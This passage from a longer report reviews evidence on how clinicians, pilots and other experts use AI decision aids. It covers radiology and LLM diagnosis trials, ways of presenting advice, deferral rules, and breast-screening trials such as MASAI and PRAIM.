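A perfect reasoner would give both sources full weight (*b* = *d* = 1) and count only what the AI's prediction added to the radiologist's own reading. The radiologists' estimates fitted *b* = 0.26 for the AI and *d* = 0.88 for their own reading, so they gave the AI much too little weight. They also treated the AI's prediction as independent of their own reading, although both came from the same X-ray, which is a form of correlation neglect. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), which compares these data with its own experiment, also reports that people gave AI advice too little weight.

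Giving the prediction too little weight could not have done harm by itself, because each estimate would still have moved in the right direction, though not far enough. Ignoring the overlap, however, can move an estimate in the wrong direction. Suppose that 10% of patients have an abnormality, and that a radiologist notices a faint shadow on one patient's scan and estimates the chance at 50%. The system's prediction is 30%. This is three times the usual rate, so the radiologist treats it as further support and, using the weights above, raises the estimate to 59%. But the system was responding to the same shadow, and its predictions for patients with a shadow like this one may usually be much higher than 30%. If so, the prediction is a reason to lower the estimate below 50%.

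Agarwal and colleagues sorted the cases by the effect that neglecting the overlap should have. The last two columns show the change in average error when the radiologists saw the predictions, on a scale where their overall average error was 0.22:

| Treating the AI as independent makes its evidence look | Share of cases | Actual change in error | Change for a perfect reasoner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker than it is, or about right | 25.1% | −0.095 | −0.208 |
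| Stronger than it is | 52.4% | +0.032 | −0.010 |
| As if it pointed the other way | 22.5% | +0.042 | −0.085 |

Weighted by their shares, the actual changes average almost zero, while a perfect reasoner would have reduced the average error by about 0.08, or a third. The radiologists failed to use a lot of useful information in the system's predictions.

Agarwal and colleagues calculate that, given how the radiologists behaved, a hospital should usually let either the radiologist or the system decide a case alone. Even if missed diagnoses were extremely harmful, radiologists would read only about half the cases, mostly without seeing the prediction. This calculation considers one abnormality at a time and assumes that the radiologists' habits are fixed, but they may not be, because participants had seen only 50 example cases before they started. The radiologists also differed from one another,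 with 48% doing better when they saw the predictions. Martin (2026) reports in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* that the gains were larger among those who judged their own accuracy well.

Doctors in real hospitals do change how they use AI, though not necessarily for the better. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists through more than 100,000 scans after a hospital system introduced software that flags blood clots in the lungs. At first the radiologists rejected 30% of the clots it flagged. By the second year they rejected 12%. Patient mortality did not change. The radiologists may have learned that the software was reliable, or they may have stopped checking it carefully, and we can't tell which from rates of agreement.

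### Doctors and patients with a chatbot

Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, can use a patient's written history as well as an image, which removes one of the radiologists' advantages over CheXpert. At the end of 2023, the best-known early trial, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), gave 50 American physicians an hour to work through up to six difficult written cases. All of them could use their normal reference sources, and half could also use OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023. Graders who didn't know which group an answer came from scored the diagnoses and the reasoning behind them.

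The physicians' median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, an estimated difference of 2 percentage points (95% confidence interval −4 to 8). GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The review *Augmentation or erosion* points out that the interval rules out a large benefit to the physicians but not a modest one, and that nobody tested why they didn't benefit more. They may have asked poor questions or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression.

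The same model, GPT-4, helped physicians more with treatment decisions than with diagnosis. Goh's team studied treatment decisions in *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning* (2024). According to *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*, the 92 participants scored 6.5 percentage points higher with GPT-4 and spent about two minutes longer on each case.

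The 92% score is weaker evidence for letting the model decide than it looks. It comes from three runs on six cases, using a prompt the researchers had already refined. More fundamentally, clinicians had already questioned the patients, examined them and selected the relevant findings for the written cases, so GPT-4 worked alone only on the last step. The physicians in the study had no patient in front of them and couldn't know anything the text left out. Written cases like these contain no broken legs, so they can't measure the contribution that Meehl thought might require a person. Goh and colleagues warn against reading the result as support for diagnosis without a physician.

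*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a later trial in which nobody prepared the facts. The trial asked 1,298 British adults to imagine themselves in one of ten medical situations, name conditions that might explain the symptoms, and choose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some participants used one of three models from 2024 (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), while a control group used whatever they normally would, most often a web search or their own knowledge.

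When the researchers gave the models the full description directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. In conversations with participants, the models named one in only about 69% of cases, and the participants named one in fewer than 34.5% of their final answers. Participants in the control group named one significantly more often. The groups did about equally well at choosing what to do, and most participants in every group chose wrongly.

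The models' advantage disappeared in two steps. First, people left out important facts. In a sample of 30 conversations, 16 began with only part of the necessary information. Then people had to pick out the correct suggestions from those the model gave, only 34% of which were correct, and they did little better than chance. The models also responded inconsistently. Two people described the symptoms of the same kind of brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but one was told to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

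Bean and colleagues found that neither medical exam questions nor conversations with simulated patients predicted these failures. A model's score when it worked alone from a description written by doctors did not predict how well it would help someone at home with a headache. The system could not work without the person here either, because the patient was the only source of the facts.

### A model that checks clinicians' work

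At Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, clinicians wrote notes and made decisions as usual while GPT-4o checked their work in the background and warned them of likely errors. They could then change the plan or leave it. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared clinicians with and without this tool across 39,849 visits. Independent physicians who reviewed the notes found that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors, or about one fewer per 18 visits, and 13% fewer treatment errors.

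These results from real clinics are encouraging, but several of the researchers worked for Penda or for OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o. The reviewers also judged written notes, so a tool that prompts clinicians to write fuller notes could reduce apparent errors more than it improves care. Among patients the clinics later called, 3.8% of those treated with the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance.

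*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026) reports a later randomised trial of the tool. Researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the model, again GPT-4o, and the officers treated 9,691 patients at 16 clinics between April and July 2025. Within 14 days, treatment had failed for 2.2% of patients in the group with the model and 2.0% in the other. After statistical adjustment, the estimate favoured the model, with an odds ratio of 0.77, but the confidence interval of 0.55 to 1.08 is compatible with a substantial benefit, no benefit or slight harm. The trial found no sign that the tool was unsafe.

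The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* reports that clinicians with the model nevertheless wrote better notes and made better recommendations. Both findings can be true, because most primary care patients recover whatever the clinician does. Only 196 treatments failed in the whole trial, so a modest benefit would be hard to detect. Such a benefit may still matter greatly to a few patients. Michigan Public (2026) quotes a clinician who says that without the tool she would have missed a diagnosis in a child, which a specialist later confirmed.

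Neither Kenyan study measured how GPT-4o would have done alone, so they can't show whether the clinicians improved on the model. All these language model trials tested models from 2023 or 2024. Newer models would probably score higher on written cases and might get more information from patients by asking better questions, but these trials can't show how much of the gap between the model alone and the assisted person would remain.

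### Should the person be removed?

One could conclude from this evidence that people should stop deciding cases where a system is measurably better than they are. If the X-ray program is right in 95% of cases and radiologists lower that to 93% by overruling it, 2 more patients in every 100 get a wrong answer because humans have the final say. That loss is real even though nobody can identify the patients in advance. Seventy years of comparisons between formulas and experts support this conclusion, as does the meta-analysis, in which people with a better system did worse than the system alone. Leaving these cases to the program would also free radiologists to spend time on patients who need it more.

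The 5% error rate already includes unpredictable errors, at least of the kinds that came up in testing, so the fact that nobody can predict the program's failures is not a good reply to this argument. Radiologists can't prevent a strange error if they can't tell it from a correct answer. But they might recognise an error they couldn't have predicted, as anyone would if the program described a healthy heart on an X-ray of a knee. The case for keeping them depends on how often they catch such errors and how many correct answers they change to wrong ones.

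A system's average accuracy on a test is weak evidence of how well it handles kinds of cases the test didn't contain. A test of 1,000 patients has an 82% chance of including nobody with a condition that affects one in 5,000. Even when rare cases appear, they hardly affect the average, but they can matter more than all the others. Suppose that 10 of 10,000 patients have a rare and dangerous condition, and that the program misses all 10 while the radiologists miss only 2. The program's accuracy falls only from 95% to 94.9%. It makes about 300 fewer errors than the radiologists among the other patients and 8 more among these 10. The hospital is better off with the radiologists if missing the dangerous condition does more than about 37 times as much harm as an ordinary error.

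A program's test score may also no longer apply if conditions change later, such as when a hospital buys a new scanner or starts treating a different population. The drop in accuracy can be large. In Bean's trial, the models became far less likely to name a relevant condition because the description came from a member of the public instead of a doctor.

Deliberate manipulation is worse because the errors no longer occur at random. A fraudster who finds one kind of loan application that a program wrongly approves can submit it a thousand times, however accurate the program is on honest applications. A clerk might become suspicious of the repeated applications, but a program that judges each one separately would not. The fraudster can also exploit the same weakness at every branch that uses the program, whereas different clerks make different mistakes.

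But this reply assumes that the person will notice an unforeseen failure, and they may not, even when they are the only safeguard against it. People make mistakes in rare cases too, and may never have seen the condition that the program misses. A radiologist who has watched the program be right for a year has good reason to stop doubting it, and may have lost some skill through lack of practice. Designers can also give the system more of the facts that only the person used to have, as happened when language models began to read clinical notes.

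### What evidence would decide?

For routine cases, a hospital can count what the two sides disagree about if it keeps a log like the one proposed for the compressor and adds the final decisions. About 200 overrides with known outcomes would usually be enough to show that radiologists are right in 60% of them rather than 50%.

Each patient's true condition is the hardest information to obtain. If doctors order further tests only for flagged patients, they never find out about errors among the rest. *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) describes a study at two Nigerian clinics that addressed this problem. Health workers wrote a care plan for each patient and could revise it after feedback from a language model. Physicians then examined and treated the same patients, and judged both versions of the plan without knowing which was which. Laboratory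 tests for common conditions provided a further check. A similar study could add the model's own plan as a third version to compare the person alone, the assisted person and the system alone on real patients, though the model's plan would still depend on a health worker's notes.

A hospital that wants to know whether its staff catch a program's rare failures can't easily wait for them to happen. If a dangerous case occurs once in 5,000 patients, it needs about a million patients to see 200 of them. It can instead mix known examples into the normal workload, such as scans of rare diseases, images from an unfamiliar machine and files altered to fool the program, provided that no real patient's treatment depends on them. The test should take place after the staff have used the program for many months, since people are likely to check a new system more carefully. If the staff catch 40 out of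 50 such cases, there is a strong argument for keeping their review, but if they catch only 5, the hospital is paying for a review that misses most of these failures. The result applies only to the kinds of failure included in the test, so it can't show how well the staff would handle one that nobody had imagined.

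## How should advice be given so that its errors are caught?

If a hospital's staff catch only 5 of 50 planted errors, the hospital can change how the program's advice is presented to them before it gives up on their review. A radiologist can see the same recommendation before or after looking at the scan, as a verdict or as an objection to their own report, and with or without an indication of how reliable it is. These choices affect what the radiologist has to do, how long it takes and which errors go uncaught.

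### Answering first

The simplest change is to hide the advice until the person has committed to an answer. A radiologist who first sees the AI's finding of "no abnormality" may miss a faint shadow, but one who has already reported the shadow needs a reason to withdraw the report. Researchers call designs that make people think before they use advice *cognitive forcing*. Zana Buçinca's group tested such designs in 2021 on judgments about nutrition, and *Using Imperfect AI to Support High-Stakes Decisions* (Zhang, 2025) reviews that work and later studies. Asking for an initial answer, or making people wait before the advice appears, can reduce over-reliance, but users dislike both.

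Their dislike is understandable, because they do the whole task and then have to read the advice. Answering first can also make people too reluctant to change their answer, which may be why the knee radiologists, who worked this way, rejected so much correct advice. A design that leads people to reject correct advice along with wrong advice is better suited to people who are more accurate than their system, such as the compressor operator, than to people who are less accurate.

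### Letting a second person break the tie

If people cling to their first answers, someone who hasn't yet answered can settle a disagreement between a person and an AI system. *Beyond AI advice* examines this arrangement, called a *hybrid confirmation tree*. A person and an AI system judge each case separately. If they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person judges the case, also without advice, and the majority wins. This way, at least one person always reaches the final answer unaided.

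The researchers reanalysed ten existing datasets rather than running a new trial. The tasks ranged from diagnosing skin cancer to spotting fake videos. They calculated what the tree would have decided for every possible pair of unaided people, and compared this with the decisions of people who had received the AI's advice. The tree was more accurate in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points, and by 4.45 points when they pooled the data (95% credible interval 3.73 to 5.27). It needed the second person in 22% to 49% of cases.

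The difference comes from how each arrangement settles disagreements. Applied to 1,000 cases, the averages in the paper give these numbers of right decisions:

| Disagreement | Cases | Advised person right | Tiebreaker right |
|---|---|---|---|
| System right, first person wrong | 210 | 71 | 149 |
| System wrong, first person right | 130 | 104 | 61 |
| Total | 340 | 175 | 210 |

Advised people accepted 34% of the system's right corrections, while tiebreakers agreed with 71% of them. But advised people were better at catching the system's errors, rejecting 80% of its wrong corrections compared with 47% for tiebreakers. The tree was more accurate overall because the system was right in 77% of all cases. When the system was wrong, the tree was about 12 points less accurate than advised people and 17 points less accurate than people without advice.

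Two parties can make the same error because something misleads them both, such as a blurred image, or because one copies the other. Keeping their judgments separate prevents the copying. In the earlier example of the rare disease, two independent flags meant an 83% chance of illness. If the physician instead sees the system's flags first, confirms all the true ones and goes along with one in five of the false ones, then 700 ill people and 1,998 healthy people carry both flags. The chance of illness falls to 26% because the physician's agreement is now much weaker evidence.

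However, separation can't make a blurred image clearer. If the errors had been fully independent, tiebreakers would have rejected wrong answers about as often as they confirmed right ones. They rejected wrong answers much less often because people tended to misjudge the same cases as the system.

If errors were independent, the tree would work well for the compressor. Two operators who are each right 77% of the time, with a detector that is right 69% of the time, would together be right 84% of the time and need the second operator in 40% of cases. A single operator with advice would match this accuracy by accepting 77% of the detector's right corrections and only 23% of its wrong ones. The endoscopists in the colorectal study accepted 77% of the right corrections and 36% of the wrong ones.

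The comparison somewhat favours the tree, because the tree uses more labour. The researchers did not test how advised people would do if they could also consult a colleague in a third of cases, so some of the gain may come from the extra person. The gain also depends heavily on that person's skill. In five of the datasets, a tiebreaker from the most accurate third of participants put the tree 5.6 to 17 points ahead of advice, depending on the skill of the first person. A tiebreaker from the least accurate third put it 1 to 3.3 points behind. A hospital that adopts the tree should therefore give the disagreements to its senior staff. A plant with only one operator on the night shift can't use the tree, because there is no second person to break ties.

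### Recommending, criticising or informing

In the arrangements so far, the system produces a complete answer. An experiment on flight planning shows how such an answer can mislead experts who do look at the alternatives. Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994), in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, gave 30 airline pilots four flights with bad weather on the planned route. Ten pilots drew new routes themselves, and the computer worked out the fuel and arrival times. Another ten could also ask the computer for the shortest route within limits they set on turbulence and rain. The last ten had all these tools and saw a suggested route as soon as the case opened. These are the numbers of pilots, out of ten, who made certain choices on the first three flights:

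| Choice | Drew routes only | Could ask for a route | Saw a route at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| First flight: took the computer's route, which passed close to a storm | 2 | 9 | 9 |
| Second flight: missed the faster northern route | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Third flight: took the computer's poor route | 1 | 3 | 4 |

On the third flight, the computer treated the weather forecast as certain and suggested a route between two severe storms that might grow together. Nine of the ten pilots who saw this route at once worked out different kinds of route in detail, more than in either other group. But several of them rejected the western alternative because of moderate turbulence near its end, then returned to the computer's route without considering that the forecast might be wrong. One said afterwards that he would have preferred the western route. Checking only whether the pilots had considered alternatives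 would not have revealed this problem.

Drawing a route leg by leg made pilots zoom in where it passed near the storm, and they began to ask what would happen if the storm moved. This extra thought sometimes led to less efficient routes. On the second flight, four pilots chose southern routes that took about eight minutes longer and used 3% more fuel. On the third, one pilot went all the way around the storms and used 24% more fuel than on the more reasonable western route. Layton and colleagues did not report how long the planning took.

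The result for the poor route is suggestive at most, because with ten pilots in a group, chance alone would produce a gap as large as four against one about 30% of the time. The evidence for a difference on the first flight is much stronger (*p* < 0.004), but all the routes on that flight were reasonable. Layton and colleagues suggest that the computer should show the best route on each side of a storm, so that pilots have to compare them. They also warn that pilots may then consider no other routes. The sepsis experiment supports this warning, since physicians who saw several options followed poor lists as readily as good ones.

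Linda Onnasch and colleagues found a similar trade-off in a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments. More automation improved performance when the automation worked and worsened performance when it failed. The harm was most likely once the automation went beyond analysing information (the second of the four stages that Parasuraman and colleagues described) to choosing the action (the third).

A *critiquing system* stays out of that third stage until the person has chosen. A report from DRDC Valcartier, a Canadian defence research centre, defines it as software that takes a problem and the user's partial or finished solution, and returns a critique. It can work with limited knowledge because it can recognise certain mistakes without being able to solve the whole problem. In the chemical plant, it would stay silent until the operator decided to keep the compressor running, and then point out that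 the vibration had doubled since last week.

The best-known test of critiquing was in blood banking, where laboratory staff identify antibodies in a patient's blood that could attack transfused cells. In *The antibody identification assistant (AIDA)*, Guerlain, Smith and colleagues (1995) compared medical technologists who used a critiquing system with technologists who had no decision support. Those with the system made significantly fewer misdiagnoses across four cases (*p* < 0.000005). This is strong evidence that the system improved the technologists' performance, but it can't show that critiques work better than recommendations, because no group received recommendations.

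A critique takes up the person's time only when the software finds a fault, but the person may take the absence of a critique as approval. In the earlier calculation for the compressor, the operator and the detector were both wrong in 7 cases out of 100, and a critic based on that detector would flag none of them.

Software can also provide information without a recommendation. Zhang interviewed four professional pilots about AI in the cockpit. They worried more about whether the system could handle unusual situations than about being unable to see how it worked. In a second study, pilots objected that checking whether each recommendation was right would burden them more than it helped. Zhang argues that a finished recommendation forces people to reason backwards from an answer they had no part in, while help with each step, such as showing pilots which airports are still open before they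 divert, lets them reason forwards. Zhang thinks a recommendation can still be useful, but that it should come near the end of this process.

Sivaraman, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, tested eight kinds of AI information with 25 physicians, who thought aloud as they decided how to treat complex sepsis cases. In one display, physicians picked a plan and then saw the estimated risk that the patient would need a second-line drug and how often doctors had chosen that plan for similar patients. The physicians valued information more when it fitted their current goal and added to what they already knew. Small studies based on interviews and thinking aloud can show how experts use information, but not how many wrong decisions it prevents. Information without a verdict can also do harm, since the notes in the Ohio State experiment misled nurses somewhat even when shown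 without a percentage.

### Showing when the advice is reliable

People could catch more errors if the system marked the recommendations most likely to be wrong. According to Zhang's review, showing how uncertain a system is about each recommendation has repeatedly helped people rely on it more appropriately. But AI systems can be wrong with high confidence. In the earlier example of an aid that marks some answers as "sure", following only those answers raised a person's accuracy from 80% to 85%. If the hospital buys a new scanner and the aid is then right on only 70% of its "sure" answers, down from 90%, following them lowers the person's accuracy from 80% to 75%.

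A *graded alarm* turns confidence into a few levels. Take the detector that raised 5,085 alarms in 100,000 cases, of which 90, or 1.8%, were true. Suppose that it now shows a red light when the evidence passes the strictest threshold in the earlier table, and an amber one for the rest:

| Light | Alarms | True alarms | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 143 | 43 | 30% |
| Amber | 4,942 | 47 | 1% |

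A person who has time for 1,000 alarms can check every red one and spend the remaining time on amber ones. They will find about 10 events they would otherwise have missed, compared with 3.5 when all the alarms look alike. With a single alarm whose threshold suits their workload, they would find 14, so the red and amber levels also have to fit the time available. Amber alarms also add a risk, because anyone who learns to ignore them will ignore more than half of the true alarms.

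Another approach is to show how the system reached its advice. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* (Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, 2023) tested this approach with 193 novices, mostly students, who chose between two uncrewed vehicles for each of 120 missions. An automated aid scored both vehicles on travel time, fuel and how easily they could be detected, then recommended one. Some participants saw only the scores. Others also saw which hazards the aid had counted and how much each had changed the score, so they could notice if it had left one out.

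Participants made correct decisions faster with the fuller display, taking 13.5 seconds compared with 18.0 seconds with the simpler one. They also accepted correct advice and correctly judged the information behind it more often, in 94% of cases instead of 88%. But they did not reject wrong advice more often. When the aid was 90% reliable, they rejected 65% of its wrong recommendations with the fuller display and 67% with the simpler one. Gegoff and colleagues suspect that people looked less closely at the details once they had learned that the aid was usually right. The study did not directly measure what participants looked at, and it had no group working without the aid.

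Verbal or visual explanations have a similar weakness. In an experiment Zhang describes, 200 people guessed someone's profession from a short biography. All of them saw an AI recommendation, and some also saw an explanation of which features of the text had led to it. The explanations reduced over-reliance on the AI when the biographies were easy. They helped less as the biographies got harder, and on the hardest they tended to increase agreement with wrong advice. A person needs some idea of the right answer to see that the system has picked out the wrong words. In a second experiment, in which 34 people classified images, explanations had no significant effect.

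Fluent explanations may be the most persuasive kind. MIT IMES's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* reports that non-experts deferred to an AI system most when a large language model explained its output, and that help from a language model made users more confident in their wrong answers. Clinicians resisted incorrect explanations, but language-model explanations also improved their accuracy less than any other kind. This fits Zhang's result, since the clinicians knew enough to check what they read. Explanations seem most likely to help users catch errors when they point to something users can verify quickly, such as a hazard missing from a list.

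### Testing a design before use

Even experienced designers are poor at predicting which of these effects will occur. Layton's team had expected automatic suggestions to make pilots think less about uncertain forecasts, but did not foresee that this would show up on the first flight, which they had written themselves. A hospital or plant therefore has to try a design on its own staff. It could do so in five steps:

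1. Collect ordinary cases with known answers, and add cases in which the system is badly wrong, especially those where following it would do the most harm. To distinguish a design that catches 80% of wrong advice from one that catches 60%, the test needs at least 80 decisions on wrong advice for each design. If the system is wrong in 10% of cases, a random sample would have to contain 800 decisions to provide them.
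2. Keep the wrong cases rare. Staff who meet an error in every third case will become suspicious, and the test will make the design look safer than it is.
3. Have comparable staff judge the cases alone and with each design, and run the system alone on the same cases. Record the time, including that of any tiebreaker.
4. Count right and wrong overrides separately. Don't ask for a first answer unless the design itself requires one, because the question would change how people use the advice.
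5. Repeat the test after some months. In another of Zhang's experiments, 47 people became more over-reliant in the course of 50 decisions, and this happened even to those who made them in ten short sessions with breaks in between.

The results then need weighting, because the test contains more system errors than real work does. Here are invented results for a system that is right in 90% of real cases. The fourth column weights the two before it by 90% and 10%:

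| Arrangement | Right when the system is right | Right when the system is wrong | Right in real use | Minutes per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 85% | 70% | 83.5% | 5 |
| System alone | 100% | 0% | 90.0% | – |
| Person sees the advice at once | 96% | 40% | 90.4% | 3 |
| Person answers first | 91% | 65% | 88.4% | 6 |

In real use, people who answer before seeing the advice are 2 points less accurate than those who see it at once. In 1,000 real cases, people who see the advice at once override the system correctly 40 times and wrongly 36 times, so they improve slightly on the system. Those who answer first override it correctly 65 times and wrongly 81 times. But if a third of the test cases contained wrong advice and the hospital forgot to weight the results to match real use, answering first would appear more accurate, by 82% to 77%.

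The hospital might still prefer to have the staff answer first. If a wrong decision does more than 1.8 times as much harm in the cases the system gets wrong as in the others, catching 25 extra errors outweighs losing 45 right answers. If it does more than about 11 times as much harm, the staff would do better without the advice. Answering first also takes 50 more hours per 1,000 cases than seeing the advice at once, or two hours for each extra error caught.

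## When can a system decide some cases alone and pass the rest to people?

A system that is right in 90% of cases usually assigns higher confidence to some than to others. It may be right in 999 of 1,000 cases where its confidence is highest, and in little more than half where it is lowest. A hospital could then let it decide the high-confidence cases alone and give the rest to its staff. A high average error rate therefore doesn't rule out this limited form of autonomy.

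### Choosing which cases to pass on

In *selective prediction*, a program answers only when its confidence is above a threshold. Its *coverage* is the share of cases it answers. Raising the threshold usually lowers coverage and leaves fewer errors among the answers.

The threshold does not depend on how likely the person is to be right. Suppose a program is 70% likely to be right about a blurred X-ray and 85% likely to be right about one that shows an unusual implant. A radiologist would be right 60% of the time on the blurred image and 99% of the time on the implant. With a threshold of 80%, the program decides the implant case and passes the blurred image to the radiologist, but swapping the two cases would make both decisions more likely to be right.

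*Learning to defer* avoids this by training the program on people's decisions as well as on the true answers. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras and colleagues, 2017) compared the two methods using three types of simulated decision maker. Programs that had learned to defer were more accurate at every rate of deferral, and the best combinations of program and decision maker were more accurate than either alone. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) developed a way to train such a program from samples of an expert's decisions, treating "pass this to the expert" as one more answer the program can give. The training objective is *consistent*, which means that with enough data it leads to the best possible division of cases between program and expert.

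The best division follows a simple rule. The system should decide a case when

expected loss if the system decides < expected loss if the person decides + cost of the person's time

The expected loss from an error is its probability multiplied by the harm it does. For cases passed to an expert, *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024) counts one loss for the expert's error and another for consulting the expert. Suppose the system has a 4% chance of being wrong about a case, and a person has a 3% chance but needs ten minutes to decide. If an error wastes ten hours of work, the expected loss is 24 minutes for the system and 28 for the person (18 from possible error plus the ten minutes), so the system should decide. If an error wastes 100 hours, the expected loss is 240 minutes for the system and 190 for the person, so the person should decide.

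### A screening programme in numbers

Suppose that 100,000 women have a mammogram, that 600 of them have cancer, and that one radiologist reads each image. A program sorts the images by how suspicious they look. The numbers are invented:

| Program's rating | Women | Cancers | Cancers a radiologist finds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly normal | 60,000 | 12 | 8 |
| Unclear | 38,500 | 238 | 170 |
| Highly suspicious | 1,500 | 350 | 315 |
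| Total | 100,000 | 600 | 493 |

The program isn't good enough to decide every case. If it recalled only the women with highly suspicious images, it would miss 250 cancers, while the radiologists miss 107. If it also recalled everyone with an unclear image, 40,000 women would need further tests.

Among the clearly normal images, however, the radiologists add little. At a minute per image, they spend 1,000 hours, find 8 cancers and recall perhaps 400 healthy women. That is 125 hours and about 50 false recalls for each cancer found. By the rule, the program should decide these cases if missing one cancer does less harm than those hours and false recalls.

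People will disagree about how to weigh a missed cancer against false recalls, but the hospital can also consider other uses for the 1,000 hours. A second reading of all the unclear images would take about 640 hours. If it found a quarter (17) of the 68 cancers that the first radiologist missed, it would find about twice as many as the radiologists find among the clearly normal images.

### What the software decided in breast screening trials

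In Sweden, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. The MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) tested whether software could pick out the images that need two readers. Researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to normal double reading or to reading with the software, which scored each image from 1 to 10. According to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, one radiologist read the images with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. The software also marked suspicious spots for the radiologists.

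On its own, the software decided only whether a mammogram got a second reading. At least one radiologist read every mammogram, and radiologists decided which women to recall.

Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, reported the final results. The number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screenings or within two years of the last one, is the best test of whether leaving out the second reading did harm. The detection rates in the first row come from an earlier analysis of the same women, which *Augmentation or erosion* summarises:

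| | With software | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of all cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of healthy women correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%, close to the maximum possible reduction of about 50% when one radiologist still reads every case. The interval cancer rate with the software was 0.88 times the rate without it (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). This narrowly met the researchers' goal of ruling out an increase of more than 20%. It did not show that the software reduces interval cancers, because the confidence interval includes 1, which means no change.

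About two thirds of the rise in the share of cancers found at screening came from detecting more cancers at screening, and only a third from fewer interval cancers. Some of the extra cancers might never have made the women ill. The trial measured neither this nor deaths from breast cancer. The marks may also have made up for leaving out the second reading, and the trial can't separate the two effects.

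A larger German study, PRAIM, left even more of the reading to people. Two radiologists read every mammogram, including the 57% that the software tagged as normal. If a radiologist judged one of the most suspicious 1.5% harmless, the software showed an alert marking the suspicious spot and asked the radiologist to reconsider. It gave no opinion on the rest. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) calls this approach *decision referral*, because the software gives an opinion when it is confident and refers uncertain cases to the radiologists.

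Among 461,818 women, radiologists detected 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women when at least one radiologist used the software and 5.7 when neither did. The recall rate was about the same. Radiologists saw 2,233 alerts, and reconsidering their assessments led to 204 cancer diagnoses, or about one for every 11 alerts. Older mammography aids led to far fewer diagnoses per alert, although the other radiologist might have flagged some of these 204 cases anyway. More than half of the additional cancers had not invaded surrounding tissue, and not all cancers at that stage become dangerous.

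PRAIM was not randomised, and its result depends heavily on a statistical correction. Radiologists chose for each image whether to use the software, and some used it to read the normal images quickly, then switched to another viewer for the difficult ones. Without the correction, the detection rates were 6.4 and 6.0. Eisemann and colleagues tested the correction in simulations and on a placebo comparison, where it produced almost no difference, as expected.

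### What if nobody read the normal images?

Eisemann and colleagues also calculated that if the software had cleared every woman with a normal tag, the reading workload would have fallen by 57% and recalls would have been 15% lower than without the software. The detection rate would still have been 16.7% higher, because the alerts found many more cancers than the normal tags would have missed.

Radiologists found few cancers by reading the images that the software tagged as normal. In the group that used the software, it tagged 154,891 images this way. Radiologists recalled 1,905 of these women anyway and found 20 cancers, or about one for every 94 false recalls. They spent an average of 39 seconds on such an image, so if both readers took that long, they spent about 170 hours reading for each cancer found. This is a worse return than in the invented example.

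The count of 20 may be too low, however, because radiologists may look less carefully when they see a normal tag. The software also rated the images in the control group, but radiologists there read them without the AI viewer. Those radiologists found 25 cancers among the 107,164 images that the software classed as normal, nearly twice the rate in the group with the software. At that rate, radiologists would have found 36 cancers in the software group instead of 20. Chance could just about explain this difference, and radiologists' choices about which images to read with the software may also have contributed. Neither the 20 nor the 25 includes cancers that both the software and the radiologists missed.

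Another Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, used the software as an additional reader. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, two radiologists read each image without seeing the software's result, and an image the software scored as risky went to a joint discussion even if neither radiologist had flagged it. Eisemann and colleagues report that the software and one radiologist together found 4% more cancers than two radiologists and recalled 4% fewer women.

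These designs gave the software very different amounts of authority:

| Design | What the software decides | What radiologists read |
|---|---|---|
| MASAI | Whether an image gets a second reading | Every image once, and those with a score of 10 twice |
| ScreenTrustCAD, with the software as one of two readers | Whether to send an image to a joint discussion | Every image once |
| PRAIM | Which images to tag and which to query | Every image twice |
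| PRAIM, hypothetical calculation | That the tagged images are normal | The other 43%, twice |

The last row describes the only arrangement in which a woman can get an all-clear without a radiologist having looked at her mammogram, and nobody has tried it on the women in these studies.

### Eye tests and chest X-rays without a clinician

Software already screens people for diabetic eye disease without a clinician judging the images. Diabetes can damage the retina and eventually cause blindness. Staff at an ordinary clinic photograph the patient's eyes, and the software decides whether they need to see an eye specialist. *Augmentation or erosion* describes a trial in 900 people with diabetes in which such a system detected 87.2% of those with the disease and correctly cleared 90.7% of the others, meeting the targets for approval by the American Food and Drug Administration (FDA).

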